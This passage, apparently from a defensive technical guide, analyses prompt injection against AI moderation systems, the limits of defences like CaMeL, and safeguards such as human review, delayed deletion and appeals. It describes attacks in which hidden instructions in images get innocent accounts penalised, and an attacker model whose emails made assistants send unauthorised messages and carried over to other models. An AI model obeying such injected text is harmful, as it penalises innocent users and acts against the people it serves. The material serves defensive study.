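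Qu and colleagues reviewed eleven defences and found none that guarantees judgment integrity. Five offer partial protection, and six, including CaMeL, offer none. They call it qualitatively harder to protect than tool calls, because a system can choose a tool without consulting untrusted data but must consult the evidence it is judging.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares an agent with an imaginary copy whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content, so there is no need to write down a full policy. The agent is secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the copy. This works for an agent with a fixed plan, because the copy carries out the same plan. In moderation, though, the copy would have to judge the image, and nobody can calculate its verdict. The paper's proofs are also limited to leaks, so they don't cover a wrongful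 suspension that reveals no secret.

Testing can't guarantee that the model will resist every malicious image. There are 256^3,000,000 possible 8-bit RGB images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a number with more than seven million digits. A test on a few thousand of them can estimate how often the model fails on similar images, but an attacker looks for images unlike the ones tested.

Certified robustness does cover pictures that nobody has tested. It is a mathematical proof that a classifier f gives the same answer for every picture within a certain distance ε of a picture x:

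f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

One common measure of the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values. With colour values between 0 and 1, black letters covering 10,000 pixels of a white background change 30,000 values by 1, so the distance is √30,000, or about 173. If the same letters are 3% darker than the background, the distance is about 5. Published guarantees usually extend to a distance of a few units at most, and they apply to image classifiers much smaller than a vision-language model. They can therefore cover some of the nearly invisible pixel changes that attackers use, but not ordinary readable text.

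A larger ε would make the moderator worse. If the guarantee extended to a distance of 173, the model would have to give the same verdict to a blank poster and a poster with a death threat. Certified robustness assumes that small changes to an image don't affect the correct verdict, but in moderation a single word can decide whether a post breaks a rule.

Some verdicts would be uncertain even with a perfect model, because the picture doesn't contain the deciding fact. Suppose two users post the same photograph of boxed phones with the caption "authorised reseller". One of them is telling the truth and the other sells fakes. If their records are also alike, the model receives the same input twice. Let p be the probability that it returns a violation:

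P(honest seller penalised) + P(fraudster allowed) = p + (1 − p) = 1

Reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a general version of this trade-off for agents that receive claims they can't verify. They note that the proof doesn't show that indistinguishable cases always exist, since this depends on what the agent can check. A platform with a register of authorised resellers could tell the two sellers apart. A platform can also use its own database to check claims about itself, such as "a moderator has already approved this picture".

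### Repeated attempts

Without a proof, a platform has only a measured success rate for attacks on its verdicts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
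| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To limit an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts to 1%, the platform would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per attempt. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test attacks with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

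The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another, neither of which is quite true. It overstates the risk if the model always gives the same answer to the same file, because uploading that file 100 times then amounts to one attempt. It understates the risk if the attacker learns from failures. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to learn from its successes and failures against the agent in the Atlas browser. The attacker could also test each attack in a simulator before committing to it.

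In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, ordinary test emails got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 0.67% of cases. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the attack emails as well, with up to 45 attempts per case. Given the 0.67% rate, the formula predicts that 45 attempts would succeed in about 26% of cases, but the attacker succeeded in 96.7%.

Most of that difference came from better emails rather than repeated attempts. The attacking model had access to the assistant's instructions, and its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The 0.67% rate therefore reflected weak test emails more than a robust assistant. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who gets little feedback from a moderated platform might likewise practise on a different model first, though these tests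 used emails, not images.

For a platform, the expected number of successful attacks may matter more than the chance of at least one. If users make 10,000 attempts in a month and 1% succeed on average, the platform should expect 100 wrong verdicts, even if the attempts aren't independent.

### The dispute over whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, the NCSC's David C wrote that prompt injection may never be mitigated as completely as SQL injection, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Two weeks later, OpenAI also doubted that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, and wrote that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging".

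David C wants designers to rely mainly on ordinary code that limits what the system can do. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI also mentions safeguards outside the model, but its post is mostly about finding new attacks quickly and training the model to resist them, so that attacks become harder and more expensive.

Part of the difference comes from the products they have in mind. Atlas can act on almost any website, so nobody can write a short table of permitted actions for it. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The agent used the right account, and it has to be able to send email. A moderation service performs only a few actions, so it can have deterministic guarantees that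 it acts on the right account and that the action is permitted.

The claims made for CaMeL and similar systems sound more optimistic, but they are about tool calls and the movement of data. According to *CaMeLoT*, an injection that reaches CaMeL's quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. In moderation, the verdict is such a value, so CaMeL could prevent a call to delete B's account and still accept a false "allowed". David C cites the CaMeL paper as an early example of the kind of design he recommends, which suggests that the two sides don't really disagree.

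The systems also differ in how much their designers have proved:

- **FIDES:** Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that secrets can't be copied directly to where an outsider can see them. An outsider may still infer something from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes this as a noninterference theorem, but Costa and colleagues say that they chose a weaker property because noninterference would be too restrictive.
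- **CaMeL:** *The LLMbda Calculus* finds no comparable theorem and notes that CaMeL's designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Qu and colleagues nevertheless rate CaMeL's protection of data flows as provable, which is hard to reconcile with the leak described above.
- **LLMbda:** its developers prove a form of noninterference for every program in their language, with proofs that a computer has checked. The theorem allows untrusted input to affect whether a program finishes. A moderation service with the same guarantee would therefore have to treat a crashed review as "unsure", or A could get a post through by crashing the program.

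Attacks can still succeed against an agent whose protection is backed by a theorem. In tests on banking tasks, the LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The agent was allowed to endorse untrusted data, which its developers acknowledge weakens the protection.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian disagree more substantially with these designers about how much useful work an agent can do under strict limits. They accept that separating instructions from data makes sense for simple uses, but they expect it to fail for more independent agents. For example, an agent that ignores all outside content will ignore an email saying that the head of department has approved a refund, even if the approval is genuine. A moderation service loses fairly little by applying such limits to account actions, because no user should be able to choose whom it penalises. But it couldn't reach verdicts under them,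 because it has to judge what users post.

None of these researchers or organisations claims to guarantee a correct verdict. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells a recruitment system to approve it. Approving CVs is part of that system's job, so taking away its other powers wouldn't stop the applicant. The staff of a moderation service can still usefully ask his question about tolerable risk for each entry in the table. They may accept that an injected verdict will sometimes hide an innocent post. If they can't accept that it will sometimes delete an innocent person's account, the table shouldn't let a verdict delete accounts.

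## Human approval, delayed deletion and appeals

When a model's verdicts can lead to account deletion, a platform can have staff check the model's proposals, delay the deletion, and let users appeal. These measures limit the damage from a wrong verdict, whether an attacker caused it or the model erred, but they need testing like any other defence. In 2026, Discord shut out thousands of innocent users even though staff were reviewing its software's decisions.

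### Staff approval

In the simplest arrangement, the model's request to delete an account goes into a queue, and the software acts on it only after a staff member approves it. This stops the attack in the running example if the reviewer can see that the post belongs to A and the account to B. If the screen shows only B's name and a reason the model wrote, the reviewer has no reason to suspect an attack. Ordinary code should therefore fill in the screen from the database, with the target account, the post's author, the rule, the original picture and the copy the model received. The model's explanation should come last, because instructions in A's picture may have determined what it says.

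Approval also fails when reviewers stop checking proposals carefully. Suppose a platform's model proposes 10,000 deletions a day, 100 of them wrong. At two minutes per proposal, checking them takes 333 hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. At ten seconds, it takes four people. The cheaper schedule is tempting, and reviewers' accuracy rates hardly reveal its weakness, since a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time.

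A platform can measure how often reviewers approve wrongful deletions by adding proposals it knows to be wrong to the queue. Airports test X-ray staff similarly, using software that inserts fake weapons into scans of real luggage. If reviewers reject 70 of 100 planted proposals, they probably catch between 60% and 78% of similar errors. The planted proposals need to include innocent reposts with a plausible rule cited, since obviously wrong targets are much easier to spot.

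Even attentive reviewers can't catch a violating post that an injected instruction got approved, because it never enters the queue.

### Discord's bans

Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, compares uploads with known harmful material. Harmless images sometimes match too. These have included chessboards, game textures and screenshots of video game inventories, according to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026).

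Discord explained the fault in a public thread, which donn (2026) copied onto a forum in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. The software should have paused a user's uploads while staff looked at the flagged image, but a bug made it ban the account instead. Staff then reviewed and correctly cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans.

The thread gives about 8,200 banned accounts from May until the week before the announcement in early July, plus 200 over the following weekend. Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, gave figures of about 8,000 and 200, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). Discord says it has reinstated everyone affected. Other users disputed this in a note they attached to the announcement, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone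 affected by this bug* (2026).

Discord described similarity matching, not a language model following instructions, and nobody has reported an attacker. But anyone who noticed the pattern could have got people banned by inviting them to post a picture of a chessboard, which would have been the reposting attack without any injected text.

A simple program could have found the fault within hours by counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned. That count should always be zero. Testing the reviewers' accuracy wouldn't have revealed the bug, because their decisions were correct.

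### Suspending first and deleting later

The deletion tool can only suspend the account and record a deletion date, leaving a separate program to erase the data on that date unless staff have cancelled the deletion. If the model can't bring the date forward, an injected deletion of B's account only suspends it at first, and staff can undo the suspension before the data is erased.

B has to find out in time, though. B may not have opened the app for weeks, so the platform should also send an email. If the address on file changed recently, the platform should email the old one too, because the attackers who exploited Meta's support assistant began by linking a new address. B also has to be able to log in to the suspended account to read the reason and appeal. The platform should keep the username reserved during the wait, or A could register it and pose as B.

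A waiting period before deletion protects an account's data, but the owner still can't use the account in the meantime. Someone who sells through it starts losing income immediately. For less urgent cases, the platform could make the account read-only, so that its owner can't post but keeps their messages, contacts and access to appeals. If the account is sending threats by private message, the platform would also need to block it from sending messages.

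### Caps and alerts

A cap on actions per hour stops one picture from getting thousands of accounts deleted. If ordinary code stops all deletions after the twentieth in an hour, a photograph with a long list of usernames can get at most 20 accounts deleted before someone investigates.

A cap doesn't protect B if B is the only target. A spammer could also use up the cap by getting 20 throwaway accounts deleted early in the hour, which would keep the rest of the spam network online until the cap resets. A separate cap for each picture is harder to abuse. For example, once copies of one picture have led to penalties for three people, the software could send all further cases involving it to staff. That would limit the damage from a popular picture with a hidden instruction.

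Neither kind of cap would have helped much at Discord. The fault banned roughly 125 to 235 accounts a day, or 5 to 10 an hour, depending on when in May it began. A service of that size is unlikely to set a cap that low. The final weekend's total of about 200 bans wasn't unusually high either. The bans drew attention because users compared their cases and found that they had posted similar images.

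Alerts can catch such slow failures by flagging unusual patterns, such as a penalty against anyone other than the post's author, many penalties for copies of one picture, or a sudden rise in successful appeals under one rule. Alerts only help if someone responds to them, and attackers can stay below any threshold they can guess.

It is safer for an alert to stop the enforcement program until staff have looked than to penalise the unusual account. In October 2026, Meta removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against some of President Trump's policies, on a weekend of planned nationwide protests. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the removal was an error, triggered automatically by a spike in activity, mainly in an account's "reading" behaviour (The National, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). An activist account is likely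 to be unusually busy just before a protest, and an attacker might be able to make someone else's account look busy too.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, said the accounts should have been in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts extra review. It thought this would probably have prevented the error. But a list of selected accounts has the same weakness as Hardy's list of forbidden file names, and an ordinary user like B is unlikely to be on it.

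### Keeping the image the model received

A log lets staff find the cause of a wrongful penalty and undo the rest of the damage, though it doesn't prevent attacks by itself. For each penalty, ordinary code should store the picture as the model received it, the picture's fingerprint, the rest of the prompt, the model's version and raw output, the action, and the names of any staff who approved it. Once investigators know that A's photograph caused one wrongful suspension, they can use the fingerprint to look up every other penalty that followed from a copy of it.

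The platform has to keep these records even if A deletes the photograph, but it doesn't have to keep every image. At 200 kilobytes per picture, storing all 10 million daily images for six months would take about 360 terabytes. If 1% of them lead to a penalty, storing only those would take 3.6 terabytes. The platform would then have no picture to examine after an attack that got a violating post approved, so it might also keep a random sample of approved images.

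The log contains the attacker's instruction. If staff ask an AI assistant to summarise suspicious cases, that assistant reads the instruction too, so it shouldn't have any account tools.

### Why an appeal can repeat the error

An appeal can correct a mistake only if the second review can reach a different decision. The same model reviewing the same image under the same rules will often repeat its first decision.

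Suppose A spreads 1,000 pictures that each tell the model to return "violates rule 4". The model ignores 990 of them and follows the other ten in 90% of readings. If a different person reposts each picture, about nine of the 1,000 people (0.9%) receive a penalty. All nine appeal. The model will misjudge about eight of the nine cases again, because every appeal involves one of the ten pictures that work in 90% of readings.

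In general, if p is the chance that a particular picture misleads the model, the chance of a second error after a first is

P(second error | first error) = E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the pictures and the two readings of each picture are independent. In the example this is 0.0081 / 0.009, or 90%. It would equal the average error rate only if every picture were equally likely to mislead the model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the appeal fails every time.

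Using a different model to review the appeal helps to the extent that the attack doesn't work on it, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails often worked on models they weren't written for. A person is a better choice for this kind of error, because if A has hidden the instruction well, the reviewer sees a harmless photograph and reverses the penalty. The platform should show the reviewer the post before the model's explanation, since someone who has just read that a picture promotes fraud may start looking for signs of it.

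B's deletion in the original image service is slightly different, because B posted nothing. If the appeals model receives only B's account, it should find no violation. But if the software also attaches A's photograph as the origin of the case, the model again reads the request to delete B.

Appeals also bring in new untrusted content. A seller of stolen cards can try to get the account back by writing an instruction in the appeal or attaching a picture that contains one. An appeals model should therefore have no tools and only a short list of permitted answers, like the rebuilt service's moderation model.

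### Meta's bans and the Oversight Board

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) is the Oversight Board's first decision on a permanently disabled account. It concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts in general.

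More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most of them came from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others couldn't appeal, or had their appeals rejected within moments. The Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common wrongful bans are.

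The Board wrote that appeals are "not effective if they run the same decision through the same automated process", which is also the conclusion from the example with A's 1,000 pictures. It wants platforms to let users give written reasons and to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation is enough for a ban. The Board offered these as guiding principles for the industry. It made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

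The Board also criticised the gap between Instagram's penalties. Meta told it that Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for violations. It restricts them from broadcasting live, which only users with more than 1,000 followers can do, and the next step is to disable them permanently. The Board suggested a read-only period instead. This would be fairer to people who break the rules and would reduce the harm from an injected verdict, because the software could impose a milder penalty than disabling the account.

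Human review did not work well in this case either. The journalist had to go through people she knew at Meta. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that insulted her but identified the threats of violence only on a second review.

Meta can already disable an account over a single picture. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a case, announced in December, in which Meta permanently disabled an account after a human reviewer judged its profile picture, which showed Romanian fascist leaders. The account's name also contained a racial slur. Meta told the Board that decisions to disable accounts sometimes rest on one element of a profile. The Board has not yet ruled on the case.

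Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson and her husband, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't request another review. Delaying deletion gives users little protection if a mistaken appeal decision ends the delay.

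Constantin writes that Meta announced in March that AI would judge accounts and handle appeals, but Meta's announcement promised people a key role in appeals of disabled accounts. Meta told the Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so the bans are weak evidence about its new language models. They do show how hard it is for users to get a wrong decision reversed.

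### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

Some of these protections are legal duties in the European Union. Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services that remove a post or suspend an account to give affected users a statement of reasons, including whether they used automated means. After an injected verdict, B might receive a notice that cites rule 4 and mentions automated review. The notice would look complete but contain no information about A's picture.

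Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain through the platform's own system. If the platform erases a suspended account after 30 days, someone who complains in the third month may win but have no account left to restore. The text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids the platform to take them "solely on the basis of automated means". Rerunning the moderation model with nobody involved would therefore break the law. It is less clear how much work supervision requires. A member of staff who approves hundreds of the model's decisions an hour is formally involved but would correct few of its errors.

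Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. A platform can build the warning into its code, so that the first verdict against an account never suspends it. B could then object before losing access, though a second picture from A could still get B suspended. The article doesn't cover every ban, because platforms also disable accounts for breaking the platform's own rules.

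According to *All DSA Articles*, the Act exempts micro and small platforms from most platform-specific obligations, including those in Articles 20 and 23. Article 17 applies to hosting services in general, so a small image service would still have to give B a reason.

Enforcement of the complaint rules has been slow. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't explain their appeals or provide evidence. In November 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that it had made Meta's promised changes binding and given the company four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will get a text box and may attach up to three files.

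In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) doubts that this will be enough to reverse wrongful bans. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored recorded more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission has no open case on Meta's complaint handling, though it may start one.

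### How many accounts stay lost

If a platform checks 10 million images a day and wrongly deletes one account for every 100,000 images, it wrongly deletes 100 accounts a day. All 100 are lost for good if deletion is immediate and final. If the platform can reverse deletions and appeals restore 90% of the accounts, 10 a day stay lost, or 3,650 a year.

A restoration rate of 90% is demanding, because it counts people who never appeal. The platform would reach it if 95% of the victims appealed and 95% of their appeals succeeded. The number of accounts that stay lost each day is

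lost = N × e × (1 − s) × (1 − a × r)

where N is the number of images, e is the rate of wrongful deletion requests per image, s is the share that staff stop, a is the share of victims who appeal, and r is the share of their appeals that succeed. The figures below are illustrative.

| Measures | Accounts lost per day |
|---|---|
| Immediate, final deletion | 100 |
| Reversible deletion, 90% restored | 10 |
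| Reversible deletion, half of victims appeal and 80% of them succeed | 60 |
| Staff stop half of the errors, 90% of the rest restored | 5 |
| Staff stop half of the errors, half of the remaining victims appeal and 80% of them succeed | 30 |

Multiplying the rates assumes that appeals work as well on the errors staff missed as they would on the ones staff caught. The missed errors are probably harder to recognise, so the last two figures are optimistic. The table also leaves out the time people spend without their accounts. If restoring an account takes a week and the platform restores 90 a day, about 630 people are waiting at any moment.

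An attacker who has chosen B as a target won't care about the average. If each wrongful deletion has a 10% chance of becoming permanent and A can cause seven of them, B has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of losing the account for good. After restoring an account, a platform could require staff approval for any further penalty against it for a few months. This would also protect a fraudster who wins an appeal by deceiving the reviewer, so staff would have to handle those cases quickly.
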